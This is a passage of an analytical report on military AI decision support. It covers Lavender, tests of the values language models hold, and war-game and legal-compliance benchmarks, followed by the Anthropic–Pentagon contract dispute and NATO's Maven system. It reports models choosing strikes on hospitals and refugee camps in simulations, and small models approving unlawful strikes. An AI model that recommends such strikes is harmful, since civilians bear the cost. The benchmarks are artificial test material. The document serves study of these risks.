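All of these settings change over time. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam in 2026 that engineers work alongside commanders and constantly change the interface, the data and the models, and that armies usually cannot test the updated systems adequately. An update can change a norm even if nobody changes the threshold. For example, if 200 people in a city score above a cutoff of 90 and a retrained model puts 600 people above it, the target list triples.

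A system's purpose can change too. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but operators experimented with it and later used it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that it calls for a new legal review, because lawyers approved the system for something else. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review new weapons for legality, but a single review before deployment cannot cover software that keeps changing. Assaad and Dorsey add that Lavender and the Gospel might have passed such a review in principle, because the main problem was how the army used them.

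In her thesis, Klonowska calls this constant adjustment "techno-legal tinkering" and argues that it shapes legal norms as well as software. The promise of gradual improvement makes a system's faults look temporary, and people get used to the uncertainty. This could affect the law through its standard of the reasonable commander. If every commander in an army attacks when the screen shows 85%, that figure will start to look like what a reasonable commander requires, although no court or parliament chose it. Interviews are good evidence of how practitioners work and what they have come to accept, but weaker evidence that the law has changed, which would also depend on how courts and other states respond.

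### Could a system supply only facts?

These examples support Zhou and Greipl's argument that legal evaluations depend too much on context to be reduced to formulas. Officers differ so widely about proportionality that no value of *p* could be called the legal standard, and a program that used one would be applying somebody's policy. Numbers can still help if they are used only to restrict strikes. The casualty cutoffs that some forces already use can work this way, provided that a strike below the limit still needs a full legal judgement. Other people can also read a written limit and object to it. The danger is that officers start to treat the limit as an allowance, which is how Abraham's sources describe the 15 or 20 deaths.

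A stricter proposal would have the software supply only facts and leave every legal judgement to people. Deeks's design comes close to this, and the Israeli army describes Lavender similarly, as a database that analysts consult. The idea works for some outputs, such as a report that a vehicle is nine metres long or that a phone connected to a certain mast at 9.40 pm. Such a report may be wrong, but people with opposite views of the law would agree about what would make it true.

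Calling someone a "fighter", like calling two people "married", states a fact only because there are rules for when the word applies. For a regular army the rules are clear enough, since the state keeps a list of its soldiers and nearly everyone accepts that list as settling the matter. An armed group may keep no list, and states disagree about whether its accountant or cook would count as a fighter. Once a force has fixed its definition, whether a particular person meets it is a factual question that software can get right or wrong. Until then there is no fact to report, so a system that labels someone a fighter is already using somebody's definition.

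Designers could respond by banning such words from the screen. Instead of "fighter, 0.92", the officer would read that the man carried a rifle on Tuesday and has twice phoned a known commander. This would be an improvement because the officer would have to judge the man's legal status from his conduct and could explain that judgment afterwards. Designers would still have influence, since software that searches thousands of hours of video has to select what to show. If it detects rifles but not school bags, the officer could mistake a street full of families for an armed camp. Greipl makes the related point that outputs affect how officers classify people even when the software assigns no legal status.

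Weighing observations also takes time. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours of work at twenty seconds each, but 18,500 hours at half an hour each. According to the officers, the army adopted Lavender's lists to avoid such time-consuming work.

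## What do tests show about the values that language models carry?

Researchers test for the leanings that large language models picked up in training, which a force buying a model cannot simply look up, by asking the models questions and studying the answers. Most of these tests concern everyday moral and political views, and only a few concern war.

### Models on a map of human values

The most common method borrows from the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family and politics since the 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to map cultures along two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and taking part in politics. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language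 Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators that determine a country's position on the map, including the importance of God, national pride, signing petitions and whether abortion can be justified.

Researchers place a model on the map by asking it the same questions they ask people and doing the same calculation. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) scores people and models by the same rules, so any gap between them comes from their answers.

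In 2024 Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the map and found them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten, including the Chinese ones, all fell in the self-expression half. Yi-6B, a small Chinese model, was at (3.28, 0.53), almost exactly where Tao and colleagues had put the average GPT model (3.35, 0.50).

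The position of any single model is much less certain. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the tone of their instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, one model moved by 2.4 units, about as far as the distance between some countries. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much a model's answers vary when researchers repeat the same question, σ_prompt is how much they vary when researchers reword the instructions, and σ_culture is how much the average answers differ between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). GPT-4o, the largest OpenAI model in the test, had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions.

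This result is a good reason to distrust any ranking of models by culture, but a weaker reason to doubt that most of them lean the same way. The ratio's denominator measures differences between models, so if all twelve gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio would be high even though their shared lean was real. Adding the two kinds of noise together also overstates them somewhat, as Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge.

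The wording of questions also affected older models' answers. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, reports that in 2022 Google's LaMDA gave different answers about family depending on whether the question used the word "important" or "unimportant". Johnson recommends asking each question in many forms and reporting the whole spread of answers.

However, none of the map's ten questions is about war. A model whose answers approve of petitions and accept abortion could give strict or lenient advice about bombing a bridge, so the map is at best indirect evidence of how a model would advise a targeting officer.

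### Translating the question or naming a country

A defence ministry might hope that translating a system would also give it local values. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 questions from the World Values Survey, four models and thirteen combinations of language and country. It measured the distance, from 0 to 1, between a model's answer and the answers people had given. On most questions the distance could not reach zero, because the model gave a single answer and people's answers varied.

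Translating the questions changed the models' answers but did little to bring them closer to those of people who speak the language. The distance between GPT-5.4's answers and theirs was 0.337 in English and 0.341 in translation. For Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, it grew from 0.311 to 0.345. Naming a country generally worked better, especially when the researchers asked the model to predict how someone from that country would answer, which reduced the distance for GPT-5.4 from 0.343 to 0.270. Most of the improvement came on subjects such as religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions stayed difficult.

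But a model can accurately predict what Jordanians think and still recommend something else when a Jordanian officer asks it for a plan. An army's norms may also differ from its public's, as the surveys of Israeli officers and the Israeli public suggested.

Language made a larger difference in a test about the war in Ukraine. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 112 languages, how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements. The average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones gives a balance from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian). The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, with a balance of −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Countries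 whose languages produced a weaker lean tended to have publics with a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 with the balance) and to give Ukraine less aid for the size of their economies (−0.71).

Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the models' training text, but did not trace any. Poor language comprehension could also explain part of the pattern. The weakest lean, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little written text online. A model that understood Sango poorly and gave middling answers to everything would score near zero, and so would appear more favorable to Russia than it was. That can hardly explain the results in Russian or Mandarin, which these models handle well. Because the lean varies by language, two allied analysts who asked the same model about the same war in Swedish and in Ukrainian could get noticeably different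 assessments without knowing it.

*Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position a model treats as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. It also found that the gap between two languages can be wide on one topic and reversed on another, so no simple rule predicts the direction of the shift.

### Do models side with their makers' countries?

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models short stories about clashes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. In one story, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace, and that country shoots it down, killing the crew. To check that a preference was real, the researchers swapped the countries' names and roles and also asked which had acted *less* justifiably. They tested seven small open models from American, French and Chinese companies, each before and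 after the company fine-tuned it.

Before fine-tuning, six of the seven model families had little preference between countries. Fine-tuning moved six of the seven in the direction one would expect from their makers' home countries. The three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. The odds that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 would side with China rose from roughly even to about 18 to 1.

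The finding about fine-tuning matters because a military supplier can repeat that step. The evidence of a national pattern is weaker. Six out of seven could easily be chance, although a test that also accounted for the size of the shifts gave a more significant result (p = 0.032). Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Its preference was strong against Japan or the United States but much weaker against Indonesia or Venezuela. Baichuan, another Chinese model, favoured China only against Indonesia and Venezuela. So the Chinese models showed no single outlook that a buyer could look for or avoid.

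A larger test of newer models suggests the opposite. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent twelve American and twelve Chinese models requests for help in gaining power or taking it from others, and varied the nationalities of the user and the target. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take it from others. The researchers found no sign that this difference depended on where the developer was based, and it was small. When they set the American side against the Chinese side, refusal rates for the two never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points.

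Both results can be right. Bladon and Bent forced older models to take a side, whereas Martorell and colleagues recorded whether newer ones would carry out a request. A model could rate one side in a border clash as clearly justified and still help either side draft a letter. Military decision support would involve both kinds of task, so a purchasing rule based only on the developer's nationality would overlook much of a model's relevant behavior.

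### Advice on the use of force

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2025) came closer to the work of a military adviser. Researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, the company that had announced a military version of Llama, wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, then inserted real countries to produce more than 66,000 questions. In one scenario, a country disputes a border treaty with its neighbour, and the model must recommend either accepting the treaty or sending troops into the disputed area.

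All seven models treated countries differently. When choosing between force and no force, three of them (Gemini 1.5 Pro, the smaller Llama 3.1 and Qwen2) recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. The pattern held when the researchers used only scenarios that all five countries shared.

This is not clearly a bias in favour of the West, because advising a country to fight does not obviously help it. The models may have learned from history books that America and Britain often use force, or they may treat force by democracies as more acceptable. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the type of government could matter, but they do not settle the question. In either case, an American planner and an Indian planner who described the same crisis might get different advice.

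The available options also affected the results. Gemini often chose force when the only alternative was to do nothing, but mostly chose to threaten force when that was also an option. The smaller Llama model chose force about 26 percentage points more often than the larger one. The researchers asked everything in English, and all the models tested are now old.

### Ninety simulated wars

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested which targets models choose. In the experiment, one model plays all six fictional countries in a war that lasts fourteen turns. At the start, Oceana attacks its neighbour Eastland with missiles and aircraft, and hundreds of people are killed or injured in the first day. Eastland's powerful friend Paxon has put its forces on alert. On each turn, the model selects up to three actions for each country from a menu of thirty and gives its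 reasons. A separate prompt then summarises what happened and starts the next turn.

Half of the options on the menu were military strikes, and the rest included peace talks, sanctions and patrols. The fifteen strikes were split evenly among military targets, such as an airbase; "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armies, such as a port or power station; and civilian targets, including a hospital, a school and a refugee camp. The descriptions were explicit. The hospital option, for example, identified the target as a hospital and stated that striking it would end emergency care in the area.

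Drinkall ran the simulated war with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. Each model had thirty runs, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. All three models struck civilian targets in some runs.

| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about a third | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per run (95% confidence interval) | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) |
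| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average deaths assigned to each civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The number of civilian strikes differed significantly only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. LLaMA-3.1 was also significantly more likely than either of the other two models to strike a civilian target at least once. Dual-use strikes were common with all three models, with no significant differences between them.

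In each run behind these figures, six countries could take three actions on each of fourteen turns, for a total of 252 choices. A program that picked at random from the menu every time would hit civilian targets about 42 times. Even LLaMA-3.1 did so only about a twelfth as often, so the models were avoiding these options most of the time. But an army would not accept an adviser who occasionally recommended bombing a hospital.

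The strikes were also concentrated in certain runs. LLaMA-3.1 made 104 civilian strikes in twenty runs, GPT-4o made 45 in about ten, and Gemini-2.5 made 27 in five, which is roughly five per affected run for every model. The models seem to have differed mainly in how often a run included civilian strikes, and much less in how many strikes those runs had. A test that asked each model for a single decision could easily have missed this pattern. The average number of deaths assigned to each civilian or dual-use strike also rose, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

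The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes (p = 0.763). If region had no effect, differences at least this large would still turn up about three times in four. Region had some effect on dual-use strikes. Gemini-2.5 chose 82% more of them in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56% more in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 chose 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. The models may give less weight to protecting infrastructure in some places, or they may just come up with fewer bridges and railway stations as targets in a war at sea.

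The result for civilian strikes also does not rule out regional bias. The region appeared in only one sentence of the scenario, the countries had invented names, and each model had only ten runs per region. A test with real countries and named cities might find more bias.

Drinkall acknowledges that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on the menu were strikes. He gives no human results for comparison, so we don't know how often officers playing six countries at war would have chosen the same targets. Newer models have replaced all three, so the numbers are of little use for choosing a model now. The more lasting result is that the models behaved differently when given identical instructions and identical wars, so the choice of model partly determines the risk to civilians.

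### Testing legal compliance

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, and two of the larger ones were Chinese. Its 136 scenarios come from real conflicts since 1945, with country names replaced by labels such as "Nation A". Each model had to draft a plan as the commander of one side. Compliance in the table is how often the plans respected a legal constraint when one applied.

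| Model | Developer | Compliance | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI (US) | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google (US) | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba (China) | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba (China) | 38.5% | 0.7% |
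| Phi-3 Mini | Microsoft (US) | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Meta (US) | 31.0% | 1.5% |

A model's size mattered far more than its country of origin. The two large Chinese models ranked between Google's and Meta's, while models small enough to run on a laptop broke the rules most of the time, whoever had made them. The small models often approved a strike on a hospital without mentioning that it was protected. The large ones made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when a plan had several aims. Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, the largest share.

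Five of the models could reason step by step before answering, and doing so raised their compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues suggest a simple version of this, which is to instruct the model to list three legal constraints before recommending anything. Officers could also read the list and might notice missing constraints.

A model's refusals were a poor guide to how carefully it treated the law. The three models available only through their companies' own services all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, which were just as violent. The researchers had removed the countries' names, so the models presumably recognised the conflict from other details. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to company filters on sensitive subjects. The three models would therefore refuse to help plan an attack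 in one region but provide a full plan for a similar attack elsewhere.

The exact scores should be treated with some caution, because the three models that marked the answers by majority vote (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also taking the test. In a check on 27 scenarios, each of them agreed with human experts 85% to 93% of the time. Marking errors of that size could explain the gaps of three or four points between neighbouring models in the upper half of the table, but almost certainly not the gap of more than thirty points between large and small models.

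### Whose yardstick?

A score for legal compliance needs a correct answer, and states that accept the same law often disagree about what the correct answer is. For WARBENCH, three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists so that the marking models would not have to interpret the law. The proportionality checklist uses past cases to compare expected advantage with expected harm. Few such cases have led to convictions in international courts, so the experts must have had to decide a lot themselves. The benchmark also drew its legal "ground truth" from the ICRC's collection of cases. If a scenario depended on whether a group's financier was a civilian, a plan that followed the American reading of the law could be marked as a violation.

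Using checklists to mark the sample cases raised the models' average agreement with the human experts from 71% to 89%. But this shows only that the models could apply the experts' reading. Someone could equally have written a checklist for a different reading and trained everyone to agree on that.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows how AI markers can hide a legal disagreement. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models graded the same law exam answers. They all agreed where the grading rules were clear. On points the rules did not cover, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but nearly all the models graded in line with the reading most examiners preferred. Selecting an AI marker because it agrees with most human experts therefore also means selecting the majority's reading. Exam grading differs greatly from targeting, but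 if the same thing happens with the law of war, a reading held by a minority of states would appear in the results only as a mistake.

Drinkall's measure of harm also comes from one country's military. It adapts the casualty cutoff that American forces have used to decide who must approve a strike, reportedly 30 expected civilian deaths in Iraq in 2003. The measure leaves out military advantage, so it can show how much harm a model allows but not whether that harm is proportionate.

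Drinkall gave each target a value by averaging the civilian deaths in three of the deadliest comparable attacks in a Swedish database of armed conflict. A hospital got 210, the average of 60, 100 and 471. The median would have been 100, so the attack that killed 471 doubled the harm that a model appeared to accept by choosing a hospital. A power station got only 10, because the figure leaves out patients who die later when the electricity fails. Counting indirect harm as the ICRC does would have raised the value for power stations and made all three models look more willing to harm civilians. The paper also gives two values for a refugee camp, 86 in one table and 64 in another.

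Sometimes a test's title states its political standard. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested seventeen models on the sovereignty of Taiwan, in Chinese and English. Only GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2 got perfect scores in both languages. All the Chinese models failed, and Qwen3 Max scored zero out of ten in both. The test shows that many models change their position with the language, but Qwen3 Max would probably get full marks on a benchmark based on Beijing's position.

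Jensen and colleagues avoided this problem by declining to define correct answers, since they thought foreign policy rarely has any. Their results therefore describe how models differ but not which of them a government should prefer. A middle course would be to score the same plans under each major reading of the law and publish all the scores. If a model did badly under every reading, for example by proposing a hospital strike with no military purpose, lawyers would have little basis for disputing the result.

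### Systems adapted for military use

Every test in this section used publicly available models. A military version may have had further fine-tuning on doctrine, and it works with classified data and under instructions that outsiders have not seen. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the risks would survive these differences, because harmful associations are hard to remove from a model. But Bladon and Bent found that one company's fine-tuning could take a model from near neutrality to odds of 18 to 1, so a military supplier's could presumably move it a long way too, in either direction. The public results are therefore a reason to test the military version, but they are not enough to predict how it will score.

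Some changes would probably make a system worse. Forces that want a model to run on a laptop in the field often compress it by storing its numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues did this to Llama-3.2-3B, its legal compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. If a ministry tested the full model but issued the compressed one, its results would not show how well the issued model complies with the law.

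The setting also differs, because the models' choices in Drinkall's simulation took effect without human review. An officer using a decision-support system can reject a suggestion, and few officers would approve a strike on a target labelled as a refugee camp. A more realistic danger is a plan that looks reasonable because the model has left out the clinic next to the target, or has listed the air strike first and the safer ground raid fourth. The war tests described here hardly cover this danger. Researchers could study it by giving officers the same target file with and without a model's advice and comparing their decisions.

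These tests also do not apply to every kind of military AI. Lavender reportedly scored people rather than answering questions in words, so nobody could place it on a cultural map or ask it about Taiwan. To learn what norms such a system applies, an examiner would need its training labels, its score threshold and a sample of the people it marked.

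## Who decides when company, supplier state, user and ally disagree?

The developer of a language model can train it to refuse some tasks and can write limits on its use into the contract. But a government can reject the contract, an integrator can replace the model, and an ally can decline to fly the mission. Two cases from 2026 show how much each party controls. One is the legal fight between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, now officially the US Department of War. The other is the adoption of the Maven Smart System by NATO, an alliance of 32 states.

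### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its public one. It allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, with both exclusions in place, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

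That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the department was pressing four leading AI companies to accept this standard and that, according to an official, one of the three besides Anthropic had agreed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

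On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If the company refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation as a supply-chain risk followed in early March. Brianna Rosen, an Oxford specialist in technology policy, called it unprecedented against an American company. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, she notes that the government had previously used the law behind the designation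 against suppliers linked to adversaries, such as China's Huawei.

### How the two rulings fit together

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won in San Francisco on 27 August and lost in Washington on 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
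|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might interfere | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, add malicious functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by 2 to 1 |
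| Why did the government act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The two rulings are compatible because the laws are worded differently. A company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks is hardly an adversary subverting a weapons network, but the appeals judges held that it could be a "person" who manipulates how a product works. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the lower court's conclusions under the narrower law.

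The courts disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case against the company, had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the formal decision, to say that a deal was "very close". The appeals court looked at a longer period. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), it reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's views on AI safety throughout 2024 and 2025, and acted only when the contract talks failed. The two motives are difficult to separate, because Anthropic was criticising the same uses that it refused to allow. But a refused contract term explains the Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude much better than it explains the order to contractors,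 because a shipbuilder's use of Claude to write job adverts, for example, did not affect what the Pentagon could do with it.

The courts also considered how much technical control Anthropic still had. Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The D.C. Circuit stressed the restrictions that Anthropic builds in beforehand, which had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". In one known case, Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic then worked with it to solve the problem. Both courts can be right, because Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model the military is already running, but it decides how to train the new versions that a military needs to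 keep up.

The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the designation. According to Bot Mutiny, she read "manipulate" as covering deceptive acts, but not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes.

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain but block the wider bans. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Lin blocked both Trump's order to all federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Clearinghouse's case tracker, *Anthropic PBC v. United States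 Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. That month, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Even a final victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and nobody disputed this. The courts are therefore deciding how severely a government may punish a company for refusing its terms, not which terms a military AI system should have.

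### Elected government or supplier's conscience

The best argument for the Pentagon's position starts from accountability, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. Soldiers also need to know before an operation what their equipment will do. An official told Axios that there was a large grey area around the two exclusions, and that the military could not negotiate each use separately or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* about the uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing in February that the department, not private companies, makes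 military decisions.

The difficulty is that, in practice, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide what "lawful" covers, and they can change their minds, as they did in 2023 over the presumption of civilian status. Rosen adds that the main American rule on testing autonomous weapons is an internal directive. The department could rewrite it, and a contract for "any lawful use" would then cover whatever the new version allowed. The argument from democracy would be stronger if Congress had voted on the limits, but a cabinet secretary set the standard in a memorandum.

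Anthropic had two main reasons for refusing, and they support different conclusions. The first was that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. A sensible buyer takes such a warning seriously because the developer knows how its product fails, but the buyer can run its own tests, and the warning lapses once the product improves. The second reason was moral, and tests cannot settle it. Amodei argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still wrong. A company may decline to help with something it considers wrong, but its executives are no better placed than other citizens to decide how much surveillance a country should have, and they could change their minds.

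Both arguments have force, and they conflict less than the lawsuit suggests. A supplier can have a right to withdraw without having a right to govern how the army fights. But competition makes withdrawal a weak safeguard. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that other vendors had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI accepted the "any lawful purposes" wording, although according to Rosen it reportedly negotiated safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its contract is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those safeguards differ much from the exclusions Anthropic was punished for keeping.

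The developer's leverage also faded quickly. In February the official who spoke to Axios conceded that replacing Claude would be hard because its rivals were "just behind" in specialised government work. By September the Pentagon was about to move all its classified AI work to other models, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### Whom the exclusions protect

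The ban on mass surveillance covers Americans, but Rosen points out that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners. This matters to allies who remember Edward Snowden's disclosures about US spying.

The ban on autonomous weapons protects more people, because it covers anyone an unsupervised machine might attack by mistake, including American soldiers. But it does not apply once a person approves the strike. Under the terms Anthropic was defending, an analyst could use Claude to sift intelligence about a suspected militant, and an officer could then order his death. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation. An official had told Axios that someone at Anthropic asked Palantir whether Claude had been used in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic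 denied this, and Lin found it undisputed that Amodei had confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the most public argument yet about the ethics of military AI, barely touched the norms of decision support. Nobody in it contested how certain an analyst must be that a man is a fighter, how many of his neighbours may die with him, or how old a satellite image can be and still be relied on. Neither Anthropic's contract nor the one the Pentagon preferred set a standard for checking whether a building had become a school, so the people of Minab would have been no safer under one than under the other.

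### Thirty-two states and one Maven

America's allies had no part in these negotiations, but Rosen warned that NATO members and other partners had built Anthropic's models into shared programmes and might have to remove them on Washington's timetable. Britain was exposed through Palantir, which was the main way its defence ministry got the models.

NATO depends on Palantir too, since the company built the alliance's version of Maven. SHAPE, the alliance's military headquarters, announced in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) that the system reached that stage on 22 June 2026. NATO has cleared the system to run on its classified network for exercises and real missions, and plans to extend it to all the headquarters under its operational command. The platform can run any AI model, and the announcement names France's Mistral and America's Meta as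 examples.

Some legal duties differ among the states that share this platform. Thirty of the 32 members belong to Additional Protocol I, all except the United States and Turkey. Thirty are also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, all except the United States and Canada. Treaty membership also changes. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines between December 2025 and February 2026. If software now suggests protecting a flank with such mines, following the suggestion may be lawful for a Finnish brigade but not for a German one beside it.

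Coalitions coped with such differences long before AI, mainly by letting each government hold back its own forces. A national caveat is a government's limit on how a coalition commander may use its troops. Germany, for example, kept most of its soldiers in northern Afghanistan for years. In air campaigns, a country can also post an officer to the operations centre, known as a "red card holder", who can refuse to let its aircraft or bases take part in a strike. During the Kosovo war in 1999, allied governments reviewed sensitive targets, and France blocked several. President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the bridges still standing in Belgrade. But the United States also flew some missions under its own command, outside NATO's procedures. A veto lets a state keep out of a strike, but others may still be able to carry it out.

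### Why a veto works less well on a shared system

A red card takes effect near the end of the process, when a target already has a name, a category and a place on a list. On a shared system, many of the important decisions come earlier. If the software classes an armed group's financiers as fighters, a Dutch officer may see four fighters and no civilians in a building where Dutch lawyers would count two fighters and two civilians. She can only object to what she can see, and her veto cannot bring back a safer option that the software ranked too low to display.

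Speed is another problem. One officer clearing 1,000 targets a day for one country, roughly the American pace at the start of the Iran war, would have about 86 seconds for each if she worked all 24 hours. A larger team could spend longer on each target, but a small ally may have only a few lawyers with the right clearance. Governments would probably respond by approving categories of target in advance, which would make the definitions in the software matter even more.

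A shared picture also makes it harder for a state to stay out of an ally's strikes. Suppose Dutch drone footage helps the system find a target that Dutch law would not allow, and American aircraft bomb it. The general international rule on helping another state applies only if the attack is unlawful for the Americans too. If it is lawful for them, the Netherlands could help with a strike that it could not lawfully have carried out itself, although its human rights duties might still apply. A caveat that covers only pilots would not prevent this, so the Dutch government would have to attach conditions to its data, and the platform would have to enforce them.

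The platform accepts models from different countries, and their outputs can also conflict, as in an example Major General Lynch has given. A commander first needs to know whether the outputs differ on the facts or on the norm. If one model labels a warehouse a command post because it misidentified a satellite dish as a military antenna, another drone flight could resolve the conflict. But if only one model counts sources of revenue as targets, governments have to decide which definition of a target the alliance will use, or agree to act separately.

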